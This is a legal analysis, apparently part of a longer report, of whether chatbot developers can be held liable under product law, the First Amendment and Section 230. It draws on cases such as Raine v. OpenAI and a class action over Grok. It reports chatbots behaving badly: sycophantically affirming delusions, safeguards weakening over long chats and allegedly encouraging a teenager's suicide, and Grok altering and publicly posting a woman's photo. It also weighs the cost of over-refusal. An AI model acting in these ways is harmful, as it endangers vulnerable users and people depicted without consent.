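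Goldman considers this plainly wrong, because speech means stringing words together. He argues that a court could reasonably ask who the speaker is, but not whether there is speech. He also thinks the defendants weakened their case by relying on the users' rights instead of claiming to be publishers themselves. He criticises Conway for ignoring an Illinois ruling that had rejected similar claims about the gaming platform Roblox. FIRE objected that the order broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. In its brief supporting an early appeal, FIRE compared AI output to expression created with any other tool.

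These critics are right that the answer matters a great deal. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports one supporter's warning that without protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. It would be alarming if a state could dictate what chatbots tell millions of people about politics. But a court can protect chatbots from censorship and still make a developer pay for an injury. Human speech has full constitutional protection, but people are still liable for some of the harm they do with it. In 1975 the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a road death after it urged listeners to race across the city for a cash prize.

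A chatbot conversation resembles the radio contest in some ways and the song in others. Like the song, it may be fiction, and its maker does not want anyone to die. But it responds to one person, who may have just described a plan to kill himself. A developer can train a model to notice what a user has said and respond with care, whereas a songwriter cannot know who is listening. That difference weakens the comparison with older media, although no appeal court has yet ruled on it for chatbots.

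Plaintiffs also reply that they are challenging the company's conduct, not the chatbot's output. A widow suing over the Florida State University shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment cannot protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A developer could cite Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec to show that people made expressive choices about the output, which would answer Barrett's doubt, but a plaintiff could use the same document to show that the model's manner was a design decision.

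### Separating the design from the words

Goldman calls the distinction between design and content "illusory". He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that designing an app is a form of expression. He adds that a missing age check cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring one.

The last point is now too broad. In June 2025, a month after the *Garcia* order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Age checks are therefore no longer barred altogether, but the ruling does not settle whether the law can require them for chatbots, most of whose output is nothing like pornography.

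Goldman's main objection is weak for some defects and strong for others. A parent can show, without producing any of her son's conversations, that an app never checked his age or set a time limit. Human mannerisms are a harder case because an "Uhm" is part of the text. But the complaint is that the mannerisms made users believe they were talking to a person, which could happen whatever the conversation was about. The objection is strongest for a wrong answer to a medical question, because the plaintiff complains that a particular statement was false, as the plaintiffs did in *Winter*.

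Sycophancy falls between design and content, and much of the litigation against OpenAI depends on it. The harm reached users through what the model wrote, so the claim partly concerns content. But a sycophantic model does not promote a particular view. It would agree with one user that the government is following him and with another that he is not being followed. A court could require the developer to reduce sycophancy without taking a side on any question that users discuss.

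A rule that a model must not encourage suicide, by contrast, is plainly about content, however the plaintiff words the complaint. To uphold such a rule, a court would have to say openly that the First Amendment permits liability for some speech to a person in danger. California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, on which several of the families rely, might be a stronger basis for liability than product law, though the families would have to show that the aid or encouragement was deliberate.

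Whether a claim about a model's behaviour counts as a claim about design may therefore depend on the plaintiff's evidence. If a family relies on a single terrible transcript, the defendant can reply that they are suing over words. Test results across thousands of conversations would be better evidence of a design problem. Anthropic's figures on Claude's sycophancy, for example, describe a property of the model, not the content of any one reply. But plaintiffs can usually get such data only through discovery, after the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss.

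## Whether Section 230 protects what a model writes

Section 230 may let a developer end a lawsuit before discovery even if its chatbot counts as a product. The US statute, passed in 1996, protects online services from suits over what other people post. If a Facebook user defames a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook's owner, Meta. It is much less clear that the statute protects a company from suits over what its own model writes.

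### What a developer has to show

Section 230's central provision bars courts from treating a company that runs an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of material that came from "another information content provider". The defence therefore applies only if the defendant runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and somebody else provided the information. Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that the burden is on the defendant. A plaintiff can survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that put any part of the defence in dispute.

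ChatGPT is almost certainly an online service. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) says that a model that runs entirely on the user's own computer might not be one, but its developer could make it one by having it go online for something trivial, such as checking the time.

The harder question is who provided the information. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it, so a single text can have several providers. A developer therefore gains little by showing that the user's prompt shaped a reply, or that the model learned its phrases from other people's writing, because the developer must also show that it was not partly responsible.

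Congress passed Section 230 so that online services could remove offensive posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed. Courts had held services liable for missed posts because they had voluntarily removed others, which made removing nothing the safest course. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, recounts this history in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

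### Two ways around the defence

A plaintiff can defeat the defence by showing that the company helped to create the content. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision on Roommates.com, a website for finding housemates. The site made users answer discriminatory questions, and the court held that it had materially contributed to what was illegal about the resulting profiles. But the site kept its protection for an open "Additional Comments" box, because it had not told users what to write there. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, concludes from the case that a company can be immune for some content on a page but not the rest.

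Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by arguing that their claim has nothing to do with publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, after teenagers died in a car crash, alleging that the app's "speed filter" had encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the parents accused Snap of breaching a "distinct duty to design a reasonably safe product", as quoted by the legal reference site AI Standard of Care. Their claim did not depend on anything another user had posted.

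A plaintiff cannot avoid Section 230 merely by calling a claim "design defect," however. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the duty would force the company to monitor other people's content. In 2025 it rejected most of a suit against the dating app Grindr by a plaintiff who, while underage, was assaulted by men he met there. He had argued, among other things, that Grindr should have suppressed matches between adults and children. *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a similar result in a Delaware court. The judge held that the claims, including the one for design defect, were all based on material that someone other than the companies had created.

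Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects social media companies from claims over how they design their platforms. In 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that it does not protect Meta from claims that it designed Instagram to be addictive to children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). The firm says many courts elsewhere take the opposite view. In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl rejected Meta's Section 230 argument before the trial that ended in the March 2026 verdict. Meta has since asked for that verdict to be thrown out on the same ground, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

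People suing over chatbots are in a better position than the plaintiffs in any of these cases. Grindr could blame the men who committed the assault, and Meta can blame the people who made the videos, but when a teenager talks to ChatGPT, nobody else is in the conversation. OpenAI might reply that a duty to notice suicidal users is a duty to monitor what users write. But the families are complaining about what ChatGPT wrote to their children, not about OpenAI publishing the children's messages.

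### Replies, summaries and Grok

An ordinary chatbot reply has the weakest claim to protection under Section 230. Henderson and his co-authors place models on a spectrum between a search engine, which finds other people's words, and a creative engine, which produces new ones. Models are mostly at the creative end, and any passages they copy are usually short. A developer has a better argument when the model merely repeats harmful material that the user supplied, but that isn't what most of the plaintiffs allege. If ChatGPT told a man that his delusions were true, OpenAI can't attribute that statement to another author.

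An answer that summarises sources is closer to what courts have protected before. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Google was not liable for the snippets of text under its search results. The court accepted that a snippet might count as a separate creation, but it came entirely from the page it described. A chatbot that searches the web before answering does something similar, but it may also add a claim that appears in none of its sources. Henderson and colleagues point out that the link to a source can then make matters worse, because it makes the invented claim look more credible.

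Even an exact quotation can mislead. One system answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting the part of a medical website that listed what *not* to do. Every word came from the website, but the system caused the danger by dropping the context. A court would probably have to separate what the source said from what the system did to it. The Fourth Circuit did something similar in a case against a company called Public Data when, as Villanueva explains, it let claims proceed because the company's own processing of public records had allegedly introduced the errors.

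Grok raises both issues at once, because it answers users inside X, the social network Elon Musk also owns. Suppose someone posts a fake video of a war, another user asks Grok whether it is real, and Grok wrongly says yes. X is only hosting the video, so Section 230 should protect it from a claim over the post, but Grok's answer is a separate piece of information. X could argue that Grok is a neutral tool when it only passes on news reports, but Villanueva thinks this argument weakens once the model gives the verdict that users are meant to rely on.

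The image cases look worse for xAI. According to Hendrix (2026), the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, and found the next day that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini and posted the result publicly. She is suing over what Grok added. Under *Roommates.com* that addition looks like a material contribution, and because Grok also posted the image, X can hardly say that it was hosting someone else's work. Miller (2026) says in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that much the same question may arise in a suit by three Tennessee teenagers. xAI has been trying to move the class action to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, so an answer may take a while.

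### *Bouck* and *Suddeth*

The most useful rulings so far concern advertisements. On 24 March 2026 Judge Seeborg, who is also the judge in the *Lyons* case against OpenAI, ruled for Meta in one suit and against it in another over the same type of fraud. In both, criminals had used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to draw people into WhatsApp groups that promoted nearly worthless Chinese shares.

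The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta*, who had bought the shares, alleged that the fraudsters had built their advertisements with three of Meta's tools. Flexible Format chose the images and layout, Dynamic Creative mixed and matched the advertiser's pictures and text, and Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to write new text and produce new images. In their complaint, they counted at least 86 versions of advertisements that featured a well-known Bank of America market analyst.

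The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Seeborg relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". Several of the resulting ads used his phrase, while others contained lines he had not written, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the fraudsters' prompts, but held that it was "still the creation of Meta".

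Meta answered that its tools were neutral. Seeborg replied that a service may "structure the information provided by users" but loses its Section 230 protection if it creates the information itself (quoted in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, 2026).

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, financial advisers whom the fraudsters had impersonated sued Meta. They alleged only that its algorithms had spread the advertisements widely, not that it had helped to write anything. Seeborg held that this was "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He reasoned that the criminals had chosen to lie and that Meta's tools spread every message in the same way, whatever it said. He dismissed the case but gave the advisers 21 days to try again.

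Together, the orders limit Section 230's protection to spreading text, as opposed to writing it. Under that test, a chatbot developer is almost never protected. Eric Goldman, who often criticises rulings against platforms, reaches a similar reading in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. He suggests that Section 230 may not cover a model's output if the model produces something new rather than merely repeating its sources or its user.

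Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform that recommends other people's content. In 2024 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held that it did not protect TikTok when its algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to a child, although TikTok had not made the video. Seeborg could not have followed that approach because he is bound by the Ninth Circuit. A developer sued in Pennsylvania might therefore have an even weaker Section 230 defense than one sued in San Francisco.

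*Bouck* is only modest authority, though. It was one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit may never confirm it. The plaintiffs ultimately lost on 11 June, when Seeborg dismissed their case under a federal statute that bars many state-law class actions over false statements about shares. They had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta wrote some of the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the securities statute. In July another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason.

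A bereaved family suing OpenAI doesn't have to worry about securities law, but its arguments can conflict in a similar, milder way. Its best answer to Section 230 is that the harmful words were OpenAI's own, while its best answer to the First Amendment and the rule that ideas are not products is that the claim isn't about the words. A carelessly drafted complaint might win the first argument in a way that loses the second. The family can make both arguments if it treats the transcripts only as evidence of how OpenAI trained the model.

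### What the developers have argued

An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI did not use Section 230 as a defence in *Garcia*, and that the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content. If Section 230 plainly protected chatbots, developers would probably raise it first.

Google also did not raise Section 230 when it tried to have *Starbuck v. Google* dismissed. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued over 22 statements by Google's AI tools in 2025, including false claims that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. Google argued to the Delaware court that he had not adequately alleged that the statements damaged him, that anyone else had read them, or that Google had acted with "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments on 24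 July in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, and her opinion does not mention Section 230.

Part of the ruling rests on an unusual allegation, that Google's AI generated a statement saying it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could not reasonably accuse the tool of habitually producing falsehoods and then rely on its output. Judge Adams let the allegation stand because, at this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable. Starbuck's letters to Google's legal department may matter more. He says he sent them before the 22 statements appeared and that Google did nothing. If he proves this, it would be evidence that Google knew about the problem.

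Google has relied on Section 230 successfully for years, so its failure to raise the defence so far suggests it may doubt that the law protects what a model writes. This is not conclusive, because Google may raise the defence later or may not want to risk a bad precedent.

OpenAI won an earlier defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, without needing Section 230. A Georgia court granted it summary judgment in May 2025. ChatGPT had warned the user that it could be wrong, and the court found that a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed its false statements. It also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false. Adams distinguished the case because the Georgia judge had ruled after discovery, and because Starbuck says he warned Google.

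One of OpenAI's arguments in *Walters* came close to a Section 230 defence. According to Knowing Machines, a research project, the company called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" and pointed to terms of use that make users responsible for what it produces, which would treat the user as the author. But a contract can't change who generated the words, and being partly responsible for them is enough for OpenAI to lose Section 230's protection.

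In *Raine*, OpenAI's answer to the complaint argued that Section 230 blocks the family's claims, according to Lawler in *The Verge*. Raising the defence may not show much confidence in it, because defendants usually list every defence they might want later, and listing one takes almost no effort. No ruling on the point has emerged from the coordinated California cases.

No appeal court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* said that courts had yet to address how the law applies to chatbot features.

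### A trial first and an appeal afterwards

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made an early answer to this question less likely. Meta had lost part of its Section 230 argument in the federal social media cases and wanted to appeal immediately. It argued that the statute gave it a right not to face trial, which it would lose if it had to wait until the case ended to appeal.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, like many others, and not an immunity from being sued, which Congress has granted explicitly in other statutes. A company that loses a Section 230 argument on a motion to dismiss must therefore usually go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal. It can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal sooner, but when Meta asked earlier in the litigation, the judge refused.

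Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, attack the ruling, arguing that the statute's true benefit was to end baseless cases as early as possible. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) adds that Meta can afford years of litigation but smaller services may not be able to. The concern about cost is reasonable, but a judge can still dismiss a case at the start if the complaint itself shows that the defence applies, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*.

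Among chatbot cases, the ruling matters most in those like *Lyons*, which is in federal court in California. It does not bind the state judge in the coordinated cases. If OpenAI raises Section 230 in *Lyons* and loses, it will probably have to hand over internal tests and messages before any higher court considers the question. That gives OpenAI a stronger reason to settle, and a settlement would leave the law as uncertain as *Garcia* did.

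### The case for immunity

Some commentators still think the statute should cover chatbots. Henderson and his co-authors discuss Jess Miers's argument that a model's output derives from text other people wrote. Courts have protected search snippets on similar grounds, even though an algorithm assembled them. The user also chooses the subject, much as users of Roommates.com chose what to write in the open comments box. Members of Congress have also proposed bills to exclude generative AI from Section 230, which would be unnecessary if it were already excluded.

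There is also a practical argument for protection. A popular chatbot answers so many questions that some answers will be wrong however carefully the developer trains it. If each wrong answer could lead to years of discovery, legal costs might put a small developer out of business even if it won every case. Courts might also deny protection in terms broad enough to exclude useful tools that only sort or filter what users post. One federal judge has avoided that result so far, holding in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a platform does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts.

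The practical argument gives Congress a good reason to consider some protection for developers, but it doesn't change what the statute covers. A model's output can't be protected just because it derives from other people's words, since nearly all writing does. Courts protected Google in the snippet cases because it had added nothing of substance. Two of the statute's drafters have said that it does not protect AI chatbots, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, although neither view binds a court. Section 230 is better read as protecting a chatbot when it quotes accurately, but rarely otherwise.

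### When safer training costs protection

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue that Section 230 could discourage safe design even if courts read it correctly. If protection depends on how a system produces its text, developers have a reason to choose the design that keeps the protection, even if another design would be safer. The table summarises their analysis.

| Design | Source of the text | Chance of protection |
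|---|---|---|
| Quotes only | Passages copied from existing pages | Good, unless the selection changes the meaning |
| Search and summarise | Paraphrase of pages found for the question | Uncertain |
| Base model | New text based on patterns in the training data | Poor in most cases |
| Model tuned on users' ratings | New text, shaped partly by users | Unclear, as the ratings may count as other people's content |
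| Model tuned on the company's own examples | New text, shaped by people the company pays | Poorest |

Section 230 could discourage developers from making their models safer. A developer might be immune if its system quotes, word for word, a web page that encourages suicide. But a developer that trains its model to avoid such material is making editorial choices, and it may be liable if the training fails even once. Henderson and colleagues observe that this recreates the problem Congress passed Section 230 to solve, in which companies that try to remove harmful content are worse off than those that ignore it.

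Tuning a model on users' ratings puts its developer in a better legal position than tuning it on examples written by the developer's own contractors, but the ratings are a less reliable guide to good behaviour. Henderson and his co-authors mention Microsoft's early chatbot Tay, which users manipulated into producing large amounts of harmful speech. A more recent example is OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update, which had added users' ratings as a reward signal.

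The law firm Crowell & Moring advises platforms that want to keep the strongest argument for Section 230 immunity to avoid prompts, rewrites and default settings that steer a model's output according to its content. This advice is reasonable for a site that summarises restaurant reviews, but it would be terrible for a chatbot, because a developer that wants its model to respond differently to a suicidal teenager has to steer the output in this way.

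A rule that denied protection to every generative system would remove this distortion, but the three authors worry that it would create others. A developer afraid of defamation suits might build a model that says only pleasant things about people, or nothing at all, and such a model would be little use to a student of history. They propose instead that courts draw on a neighbouring provision, Section 230(c)(2), which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Under their reading, a developer that would not otherwise be liable should not become liable because it tried to remove false or harmful output. They admit that courts might not extend the provision to messages the company created.

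For the chatbots in the current lawsuits, the risk that Section 230 discourages safety training is probably smaller than it looked in 2023. Fear of losing immunity can deter a developer only if it has immunity. ChatGPT writes new text in nearly every reply, so under the reasoning in *Bouck*, OpenAI would be exposed to liability whether or not it trained the model carefully, and careful training would at least reduce the number of people harmed. The risk is more worrying for AI search summaries and assistants built into social networks, which are close enough to being protected that a company might keep its immunity by not doing safety training.

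## How a court decides that a model's design is defective

A family whose claim survives the arguments over products, speech and Section 230 must still prove that the model's design was defective. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's design was defective, so the best guide is court opinions about loaders, cars and buses. Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California, where a plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways.

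The California rule comes from an accident on a building site in 1970. Ray Barker, who had driven a high-lift loader only a few times, was raising lumber on a steep slope when the load seemed to tip. Co-workers shouted at him to jump, and falling lumber hit him as he scrambled away. The jury found for the manufacturer after the trial judge told them that a defective design had to be "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978), the California Supreme Court reversed the judgment and set out the two tests that the state's courts still use.

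A product is defective if it fails either of two tests. It fails the consumer expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the risk-utility test, which California lawyers call the risk-benefit test, if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits.

### What ordinary users expect

The consumer expectations test suits failures that anyone can recognise. In one case a bus passenger fell during a sharp turn because she had no bar or pole within reach. She called no expert witness, and the court held that she didn't need one, since jurors know from riding buses why a passenger needs something to hold.

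Car crashes are harder to judge by ordinary expectations. Terri Soule broke both ankles in a collision in which a front wheel of her Camaro came loose and crushed the floor under her feet. Baxter (1994), in *Soule v. General Motors Corp*, held that the trial judge should not have let the jury decide the case on those expectations, because drivers do not know from common experience how a wheel bracket should behave in such a crash. Soule kept her $1.65 million award only because the court found the mistake harmless.

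The California Court of Appeal also applied this limit in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). A two-year-old climbed into his mother's new Tesla, where she had left the key fob, and drove it into her. The mother, Mallory Harcourt, relied only on the consumer expectations test. The court accepted that people may well expect a toddler to be unable to drive a car, but held that this was not enough. Nearly every injury is unexpected, so if surprise were sufficient, nearly every product that hurt someone would be defective. Harcourt had to identify features of the car about which ordinary users share minimum safety assumptions, and the court found that she had not. Because she had given up the risk-utility test, her case ended before a jury could decide it.

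A family suing OpenAI would run into the same problem if it argued only that nobody expects a chatbot to encourage a suicide. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI describes two more specific expectations: that a chatbot will not become a child's trusted confidant and then encourage him to harm himself, and that its safety features will not "degrade" during normal use.

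The claim about degrading safety features looks stronger. California courts have applied the consumer expectations test to airbags that failed to open, and the judges in *Harcourt* contrasted that case with the airbag cases. A safeguard that works early in a conversation and fails later resembles a faulty airbag. OpenAI could reply that drivers know what an airbag is for, but ordinary users don't know how well a model's safety training should hold up over thousands of messages. Courts have refused to apply the test to rare side effects of drugs for a similar reason.

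The choice of test also affects which defences a developer can use. CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, a legal guide, notes that a maker cannot defeat a consumer expectations claim by showing that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. OpenAI could not answer such a claim by pointing to the people a more cautious model would have refused to help. This favours plaintiffs, but a developer that lost under this test would learn only that its model was not safe enough, not which safer design would have been acceptable.

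### Weighing dangers against benefits

Under the risk-utility test, the jury compares the design with what the maker could have done instead. Tobriner listed five factors for the jury to consider:

- how serious the danger was;
- how likely it was;
- whether a safer design was feasible;
- what the safer design would have cost;
- what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users.

For a chatbot, the drawbacks include over-refusal.

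In California, the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Tobriner gave two reasons for shifting the burden. Courts had created strict liability partly to spare injured people the difficulty of proving negligence, and the maker knows far more than anyone else about whether other designs were feasible and what they would cost. The second reason applies especially to language models, because an outside engineer can take a loader apart to study its design, but only a model's developer has its training records and internal test results.

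The jury may also use hindsight, because it is judging the product and not the people who made it.

Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) is harder on plaintiffs. It covers only foreseeable risks. The plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced those risks and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. In a state that follows this rule, a family would probably need an expert to describe a better model and explain why it would have behaved differently.

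This resembles a formula for negligence that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. For example, a $100 lock that removes a 1 percent chance of a $50,000 theft is worth buying, because it saves an expected $500. If the lock only makes the theft less likely, P should be the reduction in probability.

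| Rule | What the family has to prove | Does over-refusal count? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer expectations (California) | The model fell below a minimum of safety that ordinary users assume | No |
| Risk-utility (California) | The design caused the injury | Yes, and the developer has to prove its case on it |
| Restatement (Third), section 2(b) | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Yes, as a drawback of the family's alternative |
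| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care | Yes, as part of B |

### The design allegations in *Raine*

The Raines' main complaint is about OpenAI's written rules for its models. From July 2022, these rules required ChatGPT to refuse several kinds of content, including self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec. On mental health, it instructed the model to let users "feel heard and understood", suggest that they seek help, point them to crisis services, and not "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, two months before Adam Raine died, OpenAI published a revision that left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

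The passages the Raines quote are ambiguous evidence for their claim that OpenAI, to keep people talking, removed a clear rule against discussing suicide. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not necessarily include a teenager's description of his own feelings. The February 2025 version still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI could argue that it kept the important prohibition and dropped only an unkind way of applying it.

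The Raines argue that the instructions contradicted each other. A model that must never leave a conversation about suicide, and must also "assume best intentions", is likely to make things worse. This is a plausible account of how the design could have failed, but the family would have a stronger case with tests comparing the model's behaviour under the old and new rules, since OpenAI's models do not always follow the Spec.

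The Raines also object to features that they say made Adam dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI turned memory on by default, and the Raines allege that GPT-4o used it to build a detailed picture of Adam's beliefs and values, which it drew on to keep him engaged. They say the model's sycophancy and expressions of empathy also kept him engaged. A jury would have to weigh the alleged harm from these features against their benefits. Memory, for instance, saves a student from explaining the same course to the chatbot every evening.

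The most damaging allegation may be about monitoring. The Raines say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that OpenAI did not stop the conversations, tell his parents or make the model direct him to a person who could help. If OpenAI had those flags at the time, it had already built the difficult part of a safeguard, detecting the danger, and the remaining cost would have been acting on the flags.

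### Five safer designs

The Raines argue that safer designs were "both feasible and obvious", and between them their allegations suggest five. Each would have prevented something different.

**Refusal.** A model that refused to discuss suicide at all could not have encouraged it. The change would cost little to make, but it would turn away nurses with clinical questions, bereaved relatives, and people in distress who have nobody else available to talk to. A narrower version would keep talking but refuse to provide anything that could help a person hurt themselves. This would avoid much of that problem, but the model would have to recognise such requests, including disguised ones. In a September 2025 open letter to OpenAI, a group of clinicians proposed another version, in which ChatGPT would respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it is not human and cannot give the support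 the user needs, and by directing the user to someone they trust or a crisis line.

**Ending the conversation** would prevent dangerous replies late in a long chat, when OpenAI's safeguards can become less reliable, as the company wrote in August 2025. But it would also leave the user alone at a very bad moment, and they could open a new chat. A developer could reduce both problems by connecting the user with a human helper before ending the session.

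**Alerting a parent** could bring in someone able to act in the real world, which no change to the model's wording can do. It helps only if the user is a minor and the service knows how to reach a parent. False alarms could cause painful conflicts at home, and some teenagers would stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to one that doesn't alert parents. The developer would also have to decide when to send an alert. Twenty-three high-confidence flags from one user are much stronger evidence than a single flag, so requiring repeated flags would produce fewer false alarms than sending an alert after one.

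A reliable age check could have kept a 16-year-old off ChatGPT or given him a more restricted version. It would not help distressed adults. Adults would have to prove their age, perhaps by handing over an identity document, and the service would wrongly treat some of them as children.

**Retraining.** A developer could train the model to be less sycophantic and to stay careful in long conversations. Of the five designs, only this one would improve the model's own judgment, and it would protect adults as well as children. Retraining takes skilled staff, computing power and time, and the developer can't be sure of the result. Anthropic could not say how much of the fall in Claude's sycophancy came from its new training data.

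Under the Restatement, a plaintiff's lawyer will probably choose one of the simpler alternatives. A jury can picture an age check and an expert can estimate its cost, whereas experts are likely to argue at length over whether different training would have produced a safer model. The resulting verdicts would push developers towards controls outside the model. California's rule reduces this bias because the family doesn't have to propose a safer design. Once the family shows that the existing design caused the injury, the developer has to justify that design, including how it trained the model.

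### Putting a price on over-refusal

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $20 million a year and prevent three deaths. If the jury values each death at $10 million, the safeguard would prevent $30 million of harm for $20 million, so a model designed without it looks defective.

Now suppose that the safeguard also wrongly interrupts 1 percent of the service's 100 million conversations a year, or one million conversations. If each interruption costs the user $15 in lost time and help, the safeguard's total cost rises by $15 million to $35 million. The same decision now looks justified, but the table shows how easily the answer changes again.

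| Assumptions | Harm prevented | Total cost | Is leaving it out a defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrongful interruptions | $30 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 1% interrupted, at $15 each | $30 million | $35 million | No |
| 1% interrupted, at $5 each | $30 million | $25 million | Yes |
| 0.5% interrupted, at $15 each | $30 million | $27.5 million | Yes |
| 1% interrupted, at $15 each, and four deaths prevented | $40 million | $35 million | Yes |

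A developer can show that one proposed safeguard is not worth its cost and still lose the case if a narrower version is. Such a version might cost $12 million, prevent two deaths and interrupt only 0.1 percent of conversations. With the interruptions included, its total cost would be $13.5 million, and it would prevent $20 million of harm. The model's design would be defective because it lacked the narrower safeguard, even though the broader one was not worth having.

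The $15 is the weakest number in the calculation. Nobody sells uninterrupted conversations one at a time, so a jury has no market price to use. The figure is also an average. Most wrongful interruptions cause a few seconds of irritation, but a few might cut off someone who was getting real help. Sam Altman gave OpenAI's view of the harm to users in an October 2025 post, which the Raines reproduce in their complaint. He wrote that the company's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems".

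Jurors will probably underestimate how much a safer design burdens other users, because they will see the bereaved parents in court but not a million mildly annoyed strangers. Developers have the opposite bias, because they may also lose revenue when a conversation ends early. A jury should be sceptical of counting that lost revenue against the safer design. Tobriner told jurors to consider the drawbacks for the product and the consumer, and his list does not include the maker's lost sales. If a dependent teenager spends four hours a day with a chatbot, the company may value those hours highly even though the teenager is no better off.

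Some interruptions could lead to deaths. Courts have faced the same problem in older product cases. The loader's manufacturer argued that a seat belt would have made it harder for a driver to escape in an emergency, and in an earlier case a court recognised that moving a car's fuel tank might prevent one kind of explosion but make more common kinds of accident worse. If a model ends every conversation about suicide, it may save a user it would have encouraged, but someone it would have helped may die. In the example above, one such death would reduce the harm prevented from $30 million to $20 million, which only just covers the safeguard's running cost. That person's family would probably never learn that a safeguard was involved.

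### A product that varies and changes

Language models behave less predictably than loaders. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe modern AI systems as stochastic, dynamic and adaptive, which means roughly that their behaviour varies by chance, changes over time and adjusts to the situation. They suggest that courts treat a system's "safety architecture" as evidence of whether the people behind it took proper care. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general-purpose law, including tort, is as ready for AI as it was for earlier technologies, and that special rules usually do more harm than good. The risk-utility test does seem flexible enough to cover a chatbot, but the evidence it requires is hard to supply.

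A model can answer the same message differently each time, so one bad transcript shows that the reply was possible but not how likely it was. To estimate that, experts could run the version of the model in dispute many times on the same conversation and count the failures. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 10,000 bad replies over 100 million similar conversations, though the rate alone might sound reassuring to a jury.

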